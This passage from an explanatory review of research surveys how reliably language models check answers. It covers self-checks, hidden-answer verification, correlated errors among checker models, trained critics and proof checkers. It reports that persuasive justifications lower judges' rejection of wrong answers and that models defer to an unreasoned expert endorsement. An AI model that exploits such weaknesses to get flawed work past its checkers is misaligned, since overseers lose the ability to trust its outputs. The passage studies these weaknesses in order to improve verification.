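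Jin and colleagues suggest that checking the answer to a question about an image is often no easier than answering it. A model can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but to check whether a shadow on a scan lies in the left lung, it has to read the scan again and may well misread it in the same way.

They then had the models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 66.9 to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong after the last round and had passed the models' own check. Only 1.5 to 5.9% were now right. For comparison, the invented model with *C* = 0.15 would have corrected about half of its initial errors after five rounds.

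The six models are small, with roughly four to eight billion parameters, and in a comparison across five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general image questions. The preference for one's own errors is more likely to carry over to leading models than the exact rates are, because any model that checks itself brings the same knowledge and habits to both steps. (The repair that Jin and colleagues propose hides the original answer during part of the check.)

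### Checks inside the reasoning trace

Reasoning models often check their work without being asked. In a typical trace, the model reaches an answer, writes something like "let me verify this", and works through the problem again. This isn't a separate checking step, but it raises the same question of how often the second look changes anything.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to mark every point where a trace reached a possible final answer, then compared each of these answers with the next. More than 90% of the reflections between answers left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points from the first possible answer to the final one, while the text between them took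 up 17 to 48% of the trace.

The 90% confirmation rate does not by itself show that the checking failed, since a good check should confirm a right answer. The small rise in accuracy is better evidence that it achieved little. But that rise understates what models can correct, because it leaves out any mistakes they fixed before reaching their first answer.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also studied those earlier checks in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They used GPT-5 to classify the steps in traces from four models and found that about 85 to 95% of the checks on intermediate results only confirmed them. They then built a system that detects when a model is about to start a check and looks up how similar checks turned out. If those were nearly always unnecessary, it prompts the model to move on. This shortened the traces by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy, which means many of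 the checks were unnecessary. The checks that the system left in place may have been worth doing.

Surprisingly, both papers found more reflection on easier problems. A long passage of checking in a trace therefore does not show that the question was hard for the model, and it gives a reader little reason to think the answer is correct.

The checks may still be useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on reasoning traces that all ended in the right answer but contained different amounts of reflection. Training on the traces with the most reflection made the models about 4 points more accurate than training on those with the least. Nearly all of this gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections.

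### When the model knows that it has failed

Finding an error is only part of the task. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without requiring them to find their own errors. The models had to supply trick questions for a psychological test. In one existing question of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each question the models supplied needed a tempting wrong answer and could not copy a known item from the test.

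A panel of models marked the results. The original model was then told which of its questions had failed, explained why, wrote advice for its next attempt and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, but the procedure kept every question that had already passed, so the share could not fall. Of the questions that had failed, about 27% were valid on the second attempt. This is hardly more than the 23% that succeeded the first time, so retrying without any reflection might have worked as well.

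Of the second attempts that failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as the first, for instance by copying a known question again. Models marketed for their reasoning ability had no advantage. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from chance. The panel's marking agreed only moderately with that of human judges.

### Agents that can run tests

A model has more evidence for checking its own answer when it can test that answer. In one task, a *terminal agent* (a model that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer) had to complete a formal proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. It wrote the proof and ran it through a program that checks each step. The program rejected one step, so the agent rewrote that step, and the proof passed the second check.

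Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten terminal agents on 89 tasks, with three runs of each. They found the point where an agent first had a complete solution, tested that solution with the official grading program, and compared the result with the agent's own checks. The agents ran checks in 99.5% of cases, although their instructions did not tell them to.

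| | First complete solution right | Final solution right | Wrong first solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | First solutions right, if they passed the agent's checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 78.7% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 77.5% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 26.6% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% |
| Average of ten agents | 31.9% | 57.3% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% |

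When a check reported an error, there was one about 93% of the time. Solutions that passed were right only about half the time, because most first solutions were wrong and nearly four in ten wrong solutions passed. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both since succeeded by newer models, about two thirds of the solutions that passed were right.

The stronger agents detected a smaller share of their errors than the small Qwen model did, probably because their remaining mistakes were subtler. GPT-5.5 missed half of its wrong solutions, but it repaired three quarters of those it caught, while Qwen repaired only a quarter. Multiplying the detection rate by the repair rate gives a *C* of about 37% for GPT-5.5 and 17% for Qwen. The stronger model corrected itself more often in this setting, mainly because it was better at fixing the errors it found.

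The work after the first complete solution raised accuracy by 25.4 points on average, though some of this gain may not come from the checks. Based on the rates in the table, the errors that GPT-5.5 detected and repaired account for about 19 points of its 29-point gain. This split is approximate because models read the traces to judge when a solution was complete and what the checks had found. On 20 traces that people had also reviewed, these models got all the judgements right in 77 to 87% of cases.

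Even when an agent can use a computer, it chooses what to test. If it has misread the task, it may write a test with the same misreading, and the wrong solution will pass. This resembles the own-error problem in the medical audit, although Luo and colleagues did not measure how many of the missed errors arose this way.

They did find that training can improve the process. They had a smaller model write a complete solution, had a stronger one check and repair it, and trained the smaller model on the successful runs. This raised the final accuracy of three Qwen models by 9.7 to 16.9 points. Training on runs done entirely by the stronger model helped less, perhaps because the smaller model then never saw how to deal with the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

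## Checking with the original answer hidden

When a model checks its own answer, its input usually includes that answer and often the justification too. Seeing them may make the model more likely to agree, so some researchers hide them during part of the check.

In an experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models received advice on a question they had already answered. They changed their answers 17.2% of the time when their first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. Changing an answer doesn't always improve it, so this shows only that models are more likely to keep their first answer when they can see it.

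In an audit of medical image questions, Jin and colleagues took 255 cases in which one model, Phi-4, had accepted an answer, and asked it to check a different answer to the same question. It accepted both answers in 73.3% of cases. On yes/no questions, it accepted both "yes" and "no" 63 times out of 68.

Hiding the justification might also reduce the selection problem from the first section, since a justification cannot persuade a checker that never reads it. The experiments below do not test this directly, because they compared verdicts with answer keys and involved no readers.

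### Chain-of-Verification

The best-known method of this kind is Chain-of-Verification. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, designed it to remove false statements of fact. One model carries out all four steps, shown here with the paper's own example:

1. **Draft.** A user asks for politicians born in New York City. The model lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
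2. **Questions.** With the draft in view, the model writes questions that test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. **Answers.** The model answers these questions without the draft. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump, and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. **Revision.** The model now gets the draft, the questions and the answers, and writes a new list. Clinton and Bloomberg drop out, and Trump stays.

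This works only if the model answers the small questions better than the big one. On lists like this, about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. This is probably because a name strongly associated with New York is a likely next item in a list of New York politicians, even if the person was born elsewhere. A direct question about the birthplace removes that association.

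Dhuliawala and colleagues tested several variants on Llama 65B, an open model that is long outdated. In the *joint* variant, the model writes the questions and answers in one go, with the draft still in view. The *two-step* variant hides the draft and answers all the questions together. The *factored* variant also hides the draft but answers each question separately. A last variant adds a step in which the model explicitly compares each answer with the draft before revising it.

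| | Right names, lists by birthplace | Right names, harder lists | Supported facts, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored, with comparison | – | – | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, but it accounts for only part of the gain. On the biographies, asking questions at all added 4.9 points, hiding the draft another 2.9, and the explicit comparison 7.7. (Each kind of list had only about 55 test questions, so small differences there mean little.)

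The check also removed some right answers. With the two-step variant, the average number of wrong names per birthplace list fell by 77%, from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell by 36%, from 0.59 to 0.38. Nearly two thirds of the names that remained were wrong.

The wording of the questions matters too. A yes/no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the draft's claim, even if the draft is hidden. On the harder lists, 19% of the names were right with yes/no questions and 22% with open questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples in which ChatGPT agreed with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true.

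Chain-of-Verification cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks, and a search-based system did better on very rare facts. Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested only directly stated facts, not errors of reasoning. The bolt argument from the first section shows why reasoning errors are harder to catch. A checker could ask whether the scanner catches every cracked bolt and how many sound bolts it flags, and the justification would pass, because both premises are true. To expose the error, the checker would have to ask what share of the *flagged* bolts are sound, and the model can't answer that without solving the original problem again.

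Programming results fit this limit. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, applied the method to programming problems that restricted which techniques could be used. The models used somewhat more unusual techniques, but the share of programs that were correct and obeyed the restrictions barely changed.

### Training models to check this way

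Later systems build such checks into training. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a paper on a set of Arabic-language AI systems, describes training a model to write an answer, ask and answer a verification question, revise, judge whether the results are consistent, and then respond or abstain. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that a similar method reduced wrong answers with little loss of right ones, while other methods reduced wrong answers mostly by abstaining more. In both cases the model writes the whole check as one continuous text, so the first answer is no longer hidden from it.

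In *MARCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train one model to play three roles. It writes a response based on retrieved documents, splits the response into questions and answers, and then answers the questions again from the documents alone, with the original answers hidden. During training, a single mismatch between the two sets of answers leads to a penalty for the whole response. This reduced unsupported claims substantially. But because the reward depends on agreement, an error would go unpenalized if the response and the check misread a document in the same way.

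### A direct comparison

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared a check that shows the model its response with a similar one that hides it. They tested eight open models on problems in maths, science and commonsense. In the visible check, the model judged its full response. In the hidden check, it wrote up to five questions about the response, answered each one in a separate call that contained the problem but not the response, and then judged the response against those answers.

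| Model | Wrong answers flagged, visible → independent questions | Right answers accepted, visible → independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 55% → 59% | 89% → 89% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15% → 35% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 21% → 52% | 97% → 90% |
| Llama 3, 3B | 77% → 54% | 43% → 76% |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | 88% → 85% | 92% → 96% |

*Recall* is the share of wrong answers flagged, so it equals 100% minus the false acceptance rate. On average, independent questions therefore lowered false acceptance modestly, from 45% to 41%, and the models rejected no more right answers than before. The two Qwen models in the table, which had approved nearly every answer when they could see it, became much stricter. The smallest Llama, which had rejected most of its right answers, became more lenient. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest model, was already good at catching its errors and caught slightly fewer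 with independent questions.

In six of the eight models, accuracy rose more when the revision used the independent questions than when it used the visible check. The advantage was statistically clear in only two models, where it was about three points, and one model did clearly worse with the independent questions. The final judgement may limit the benefit, because the original response and its justification are visible again by then.

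Checking with independent questions also takes a lot of text. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote about 4,000 tokens of checks per problem, though its answers were typically about 550 tokens long. GPT-OSS 120B wrote about 10,000 tokens of checks for answers of similar length.

#### What happens over several rounds

In another experiment, Samanta and colleagues had the models check and revise their answers repeatedly. After each rejection, the model looked for its first wrong step and continued from the step before it. Over the rounds, the checks flagged more of the wrong answers but accepted a much smaller share of the right ones.

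The procedure probably explains part of this. An answer leaves the loop when the model accepts it, so later rounds contain mostly problems on which the model tends to reject whatever it has written. On these problems, the model is likely to reject even a correct answer again and revise it.

Overall, the models changed 10.9% of the initially correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. Asking for nine verdicts and revising only if all nine were negative lowered these rates to 6.0% and 3.5%.

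A simpler rule worked better. It restored the first answer whenever the model rejected an answer but then found no wrong step in it, or ran out of rounds. This turned the overall loss into a gain in nearly every round. Without the rule, when the first answer had been right, the final answer was wrong in 51% of the cases where the model found no wrong step and 77% of those where it ran out of rounds.

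### When the hidden check repeats the error

The simplest way to hide an answer is to have the model solve the whole problem again and compare the results. Jin and colleagues tried this with six small models on questions about medical images. In an ordinary check, the models had approved 71.0% of their own wrong answers. When given the same image and question without the earlier answer, they repeated the error, or made one compatible with it, in 79.0% of the cases known to be wrong. The researchers also graded the new answers separately and found that 8.3% were correct.

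Replacing the ordinary check with solving the problem again therefore meant accepting more wrong answers. Solving again accepted 83 to 95% of them, depending on the dataset, while the ordinary check accepted 68 to 76%. Repeated solving did not help either. In a smaller comparison, the models solved each problem nine times and accepted the original answer if enough of the new ones agreed with it. This method accepted 99.6% of the wrong answers.

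This goes against the idea that seeing the original answer is the main problem. It fits the earlier point that checking an answer about an image is often no easier than giving one. Chain-of-Verification avoids some of this difficulty because the birthplace question is easier to answer than the request for a list.

Disagreement between the two answers is still somewhat useful for catching errors. On one dataset, the researchers kept the ordinary check but also rejected any answer that disagreed with the solution produced while the original answer was hidden. False acceptance fell from 72.5% to 64.9%, while false rejection rose from 14.8% to 18.7%.

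### Contrast, measure and bind

Jin and colleagues then looked for an easier question to ask about the image. Their procedure applies only to answers that the ordinary check has already accepted. In an invented example, a chest X-ray has a shadow on the right-hand side of the picture, and the model has answered "right lung". By convention, that side shows the patient's left lung.

- **Contrast.** The model answers again without its first answer and this time says "left lung". This is the rival. With both answers in view but no image, it writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "On which side of the picture is the shadow?"
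- **Measure.** In a fresh context, the model receives the image and this question but neither answer. It records that the shadow is on the right-hand side of the picture.
- **Bind.** The model receives the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without being told which came first. It picks the one the observation supports, here "left lung". Since this is not the original answer, the system withdraws its approval.

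The rival answer only determines what to look for. If it counted as a vote against the original answer, the check would depend on which of the same model's two guesses happened to be better.

The researchers first tested a simpler form of the idea, which caught 23.9% of the false acceptances (2,809) and overturned 12.1% of the right ones (1,064). The ratio of errors caught to right answers overturned depends on the material. These figures imply that the models had initially accepted more wrong answers than right ones, which would be unusual for a system in ordinary use.

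The full procedure cut false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the strongest baseline, in which the model describes the image before it sees the proposed answer. (Averages elsewhere in the paper, 58.9% and 39.5%, give a difference of 19.4 points.) On four of the five datasets, it also raised the average of accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong answers. On the fifth, a set of difficult exam-style questions, this average fell slightly.

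Choosing the right question seems to matter more than hiding the answers. On a sample from one dataset, false acceptance rose from 53.0% to 72.4% when the researchers removed the contrast step. When they kept that step but showed the model both answers while it recorded its observation, the rate rose by only 3.0 points.

Another test supports the same conclusion. The researchers told the models the exact horizontal or vertical position of an object in a scan and had them check a claim about where it was. The information, though always true, helped only when it concerned the same direction as the claim. Even then, only about 60% of the verdicts were correct. These small models often failed to draw a simple conclusion from an observation, so a larger model might benefit more from the procedure.

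#### The price in calls and right answers

The procedure averaged 9.17 model calls per question. The extra calls do not explain its advantage, because in the smaller comparison a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong answers, while the full procedure accepted 56%.

It also rejects many more right answers. On the dataset mentioned above, false acceptance fell from 72.5% to 40.3%, but false rejection rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. Applied to 1,000 answers of which 200 are wrong, these rates give the following result:

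| | Ordinary check | Contrast, measure and bind |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 145 | 81 |
| Right answers accepted | 682 | 549 |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 17.5% | 12.8% |

The system would withhold 64 more wrong answers and 133 more right ones. That may be worthwhile if a radiologist looks at every withheld answer, but much less so if nobody does.

When used as feedback for revision, the new check mainly kept accuracy from falling. Over five rounds with the ordinary check, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With the new check, it stayed nearly the same, ending at 41.3%.

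## Checking by a different model or against outside evidence

A model that has learned a wrong date will probably give it again, even when its first answer isn't in the prompt. Another model may have learned the correct date, so many systems use a second model as the checker. This helps less when the two models get the same questions wrong.

### How often two models share an error

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for this. Two models each judge the same list of false claims. If the first accepts a share *p₁* of them and the second a share *p₂*, then the share that both accept is

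**p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Suppose each model accepts 20% of the false claims. If their errors are unrelated, both models accept 4% of the false claims, so the second model accepts a fifth of the false claims that the first one accepted. If *ρ* is 0.36, both accept 9.8%, so the second model accepts almost half of the false claims that the first one accepted.

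Different models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option questions on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because accurate models would be marked wrong for giving the same right answer.

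Models also choose some wrong options more often than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered questions about Colombian law wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

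Adding checkers therefore helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent votes *k* models are worth:

**k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)**

The nine models in that test had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes their votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item.

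A system can also require every checker to approve an answer, but this has a limit too, because adding checkers doesn't catch a mistake they all miss. In an invented example, half of 200 wrong answers have a 20% chance of passing any one check, and the other half contain a mistake that every checker misses. One check would let 120 through, or 60%. If three checks each let through 60% independently, only 43 wrong answers would pass all three. Instead, about 101 would pass, nearly all from the second half. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) works out the general theory of such limits.

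### Another model family or a better checker

Lu and colleagues compared three kinds of checking among 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters: self-checks, checks within a family (such as a large Qwen3 model checking a small one) and checks across families. The verifier gain, defined in the first section, was smallest for self-checks and largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers when their solutions resembled those of the model they were checking.

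The newer models may have gained little from self-checks because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1 to 2% of answers from two older model families. Gains were also larger for logic puzzles and maths than for questions of fact.

These averages mix strong and weak models. When a strong model checks a weak one from another family, the gain may come from its greater ability and not from its different origin. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that the origin matters little by itself. Among 15 open models, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly differed (9.8% and 8.9%). With another way of reading the models' verdicts, the share was slightly higher across families. Individual pairs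 ranged from 0.5% to 29%. (The researchers read these verdicts from the models' internal activity, and the models judged fixed claims instead of each other's answers.)

Under the formula, a checker from a different family can increase shared errors if it accepts more false claims. In the example with two models that each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the new checker accepts 30% of false claims, shared errors rise to 10.8% even at the lower correlation.

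A stronger checker can make a large difference. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small open models solve each problem four times, and a checker chose among the answers when they disagreed.

| Change in accuracy compared with a majority vote | School arithmetic | Competition maths | Engineering entrance exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model checks | +5.0 points | +5.9 points | +3.5 points |
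| Same model checks | −3.3 points | −2.3 points | −2.2 points |

The stronger checker corrected 148 wrong answers and made four right answers wrong. The researchers had also used it to select some of the problems, but it still gained 2.8 to 6.7 points on the others. It had to fill in a detailed checklist for each solution, but the same model did better on all three sets when it reviewed the solutions without one.

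Agrawal and colleagues also give a rule for when a checker's approval of a rival answer should overturn a majority vote. The strength of the approval as evidence is the rate at which the checker approves right answers divided by the rate at which it approves wrong ones. This ratio must exceed the majority answer's odds of being right divided by the rival's odds. If the majority answer has a 60% chance of being right (odds of 1.5) and the rival has a 20% chance (odds of 0.25), the checker must approve right answers more than six times as often as wrong ones. The checker in the first section's example, which accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, accepts right answers only about 1.4 times as often.

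The evidence on different models of similar ability is thin and less encouraging. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested whether a second model's uncertainty about an answer helps to spot errors. It worked better than the first model's own uncertainty when Mistral 7B (66% accurate) checked OLMo 7B (39%), but worse when Llama 3 8B (67%) checked Qwen 7B (59%). In *RubricRefine* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote programs that call software tools, and 85.2% succeeded after it checked and repaired them itself. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker, 86.1% succeeded, a difference well within chance.

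### Hard mathematics, step by step

A checker can also go through a solution one step at a time. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 80 recent olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained an error or relied on an earlier error. They marked 780 steps as wrong, and only 42 solutions as entirely right.

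The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's rates, gives the share of flawed solutions among those in which the checker accepted every step. Without a check, this share would be 79%.

| Checker | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Flawed share of accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 46% |
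| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 76% |

Llama 3.3 70B marked nearly everything correct, so its approval carried almost no information. The weaker checkers generally failed by accepting too many wrong answers, and most of them were also worse at solving such problems. This leniency is common but not universal. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also cites a specialised checker that was too strict, accepting only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

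Errors by stronger models were harder to find. All the checkers caught mistakes most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest to catch, although GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions. In one proof, Gemini stated a general claim but proved it only for a single value, and the checker Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. The missing general proof is an error of omission, a type of error that both people and models noticed least often in the study of planted errors described in the first section.

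Giving a checker more time to reason helped considerably, but a majority vote over many quick checks by the same model barely helped, perhaps because the quick checks all miss the same errors. The models in the table are no longer current. Newer checkers may do better, but they also have to catch the subtler mistakes newer models make.

### Justifications that sway the checker

A checker with different knowledge may still fall for the same argument. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues introduced in the first section, 14 models judged answers to questions about pictures. GPT-5.4 mini had written all the answers, 96 wrong and 84 right. The judges saw each answer alone or with one of three kinds of justification: a plain one written after the answer, the reasoning produced with the answer, or an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

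| What the judges saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

All three justifications lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 13 points. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more right answers, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

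When the judges saw a justification, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by an average of 20 percentage points for the eight open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six closed ones. It rose for the other two closed models, by 2 to 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 6 to 11 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Even without a justification, GPT-5.4 mini rejected only 17.7% of wrong answers, the lowest share of any judge, but it was judging its own errors, which models tend to approve.

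Knowing the right answer only partly protected judges from persuasive arguments. On a separate set of easy questions, the judges themselves answered 93.2% correctly, but persuasive arguments still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question first, helped on average, but the benefit varied greatly, and one model did slightly worse when told to be conservative.

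On text questions, strong checkers can use the reasoning to find errors. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of factual questions correctly. Other models then judged its answers with and without the reasoning trace. The rates below are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted, answer alone → with trace | Right answers rejected, answer alone → with trace |
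|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (self-check) | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The trace made the two weaker checkers more lenient and the two strongest much stricter. When a small model reaches a name by guessing, a well-informed checker can find many faults in the trace. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected 44% of the right answers, perhaps because a trace with weak reasoning can end in a correct guess.

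When the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model, every checker accepted more wrong answers than it did without traces. Whether a checker should see the reasoning therefore seems to depend on how strong the checker is relative to the model that wrote it. This is a problem in practice because the most capable models, whose answers people most want to check, also write the most convincing reasoning.

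### When an expert has endorsed the answer

When people and models review the same answer, a model's input may include an expert's opinion of it. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) added one line to exam questions saying that a certain person thinks the answer is, for example, B. The line gave no reasons.

On medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.3% when no one endorsed an answer. Its score fell by 1.9 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, by 9.3 points when a chief resident did, and by 35.6 points, to below 19%, when a board-certified physician did. The model was also more confident with the physician's wrong endorsement than with no endorsement. When a physician endorsed the right answer, its score rose to 92.4%.

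Not all 11 models followed this pattern. On algebra questions, Qwen 2.5 14B scored higher with a wrong endorsement than with none, so the extra line must have had some effect unrelated to the expert. The researchers also read the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the models reason first, so the results may reflect a model's initial answer more than the one it would give after reasoning.

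Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared how much models are swayed by experts and by other models. Four models answered yes/no questions about short texts after being told that nine "experts" or nine "other LLMs" had all given the same answer. When that answer was wrong, the models followed the experts 36.5% of the time and the other LLMs 16.0% of the time. Without seeing others' answers, they got 10 to 12% of these questions wrong, so the other LLMs' opinion had only a small effect.

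In both experiments, models answered questions rather than checking answers. If checkers behave the same way, an expert's mistaken approval would weaken any later check by a model. A system can avoid this by not telling the checker what the expert said.

### Models trained to check

Developers can also train a model specifically to find errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early example, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Paid programmers hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then rated critiques of the code, and OpenAI trained the model on these ratings.

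Raters preferred the critic model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring ChatGPT errors. Training on ratings can reward critiques for being convincing as well as for being correct, but here the raters had a description of a known bug, so a critique that missed it was less likely to impress them.

CriticGPT also invented bugs, more often than people did. Longer critiques found more real bugs and more imaginary ones. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. OpenAI also tested CriticGPT outside programming, on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. People reviewed the answers in which it reported a problem, and in 24% of them found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings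 to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on maths. One version was rewarded for solving problems and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions. Half of the solutions it judged in training were wrong, so approving everything would earn only half the possible reward. After training, each version judged solutions by a different model.

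| Model | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems had little effect on the smallest model's judgement and made the mid-sized model's worse. Training to check answers improved the judgement of all three, though for the largest model it was hardly better than training to solve. The models trained only to check also became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them (21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest, 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest), and they used less text. The judging scores do not separate false acceptance from false rejection, so it is unclear how many more errors these models would stop.

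### Sources, programs and proofs

A checker can also use evidence from outside a model's memory. McAleese and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that self-correction has succeeded more clearly when the model gets additional information. One such method, *Re-Ex* (2024), retrieves evidence about a response, then has the model explain which parts conflict with the evidence and revise the response. It found and corrected factual errors better than several other methods, including Chain-of-Verification.

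Retrieval works well for claims that a source can settle, such as whether the *Varghese* decision exists. But the source may be wrong or out of date, the checker may misread it, and failing to find a source doesn't prove a claim false. Retrieval also does little to catch faulty reasoning from true premises, as in the bolt example from the first section.

Running code can catch that mistake. A short program could simulate a million bolts, crack one in 200, flag them by the scanner's rules and count how many flagged bolts are cracked. It would print about 11%, not 96%. But if the model that writes the program repeats the mistake and marks 4% of the *flagged* bolts as sound, the program will print 96%. A failed test is therefore usually stronger evidence than a passed one, as it was for the terminal agents described earlier.

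The strictest check is a *proof checker*, a program such as Lean that reads a statement and its proof in a formal language and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. How convincing the proof sounds has no effect on the result. Unless the program has a bug, an accepted proof does prove the formal statement.

A proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Suppose a model turns the manager's problem into the theorem that if 4% of the flagged bolts are sound, then 96% of the flagged bolts are cracked. The theorem is true, and the proof checker accepts its proof. But the manager said that the scanner flags 4% of the *sound* bolts. The model made the error when it translated the question into a theorem, and the proof checker never examines that step. If the theorem used the manager's actual figures, there would be no valid proof of 96%, and the proof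 checker would reject every attempt.

The proof checker also does not check the prose around the theorem. The model could prove that about 11% of flagged bolts are cracked and then advise the manager to ignore the scanner. That would be bad advice, because a flagged bolt is still about 22 times as likely to be cracked as a bolt picked at random.

Someone therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the question, and the conclusions in the text with the theorem. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it requires a person who can read the formal language. If another model does it, that model can approve a wrong translation just as it can approve a wrong answer.

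## Signals inside the model that predict whether it will catch its error

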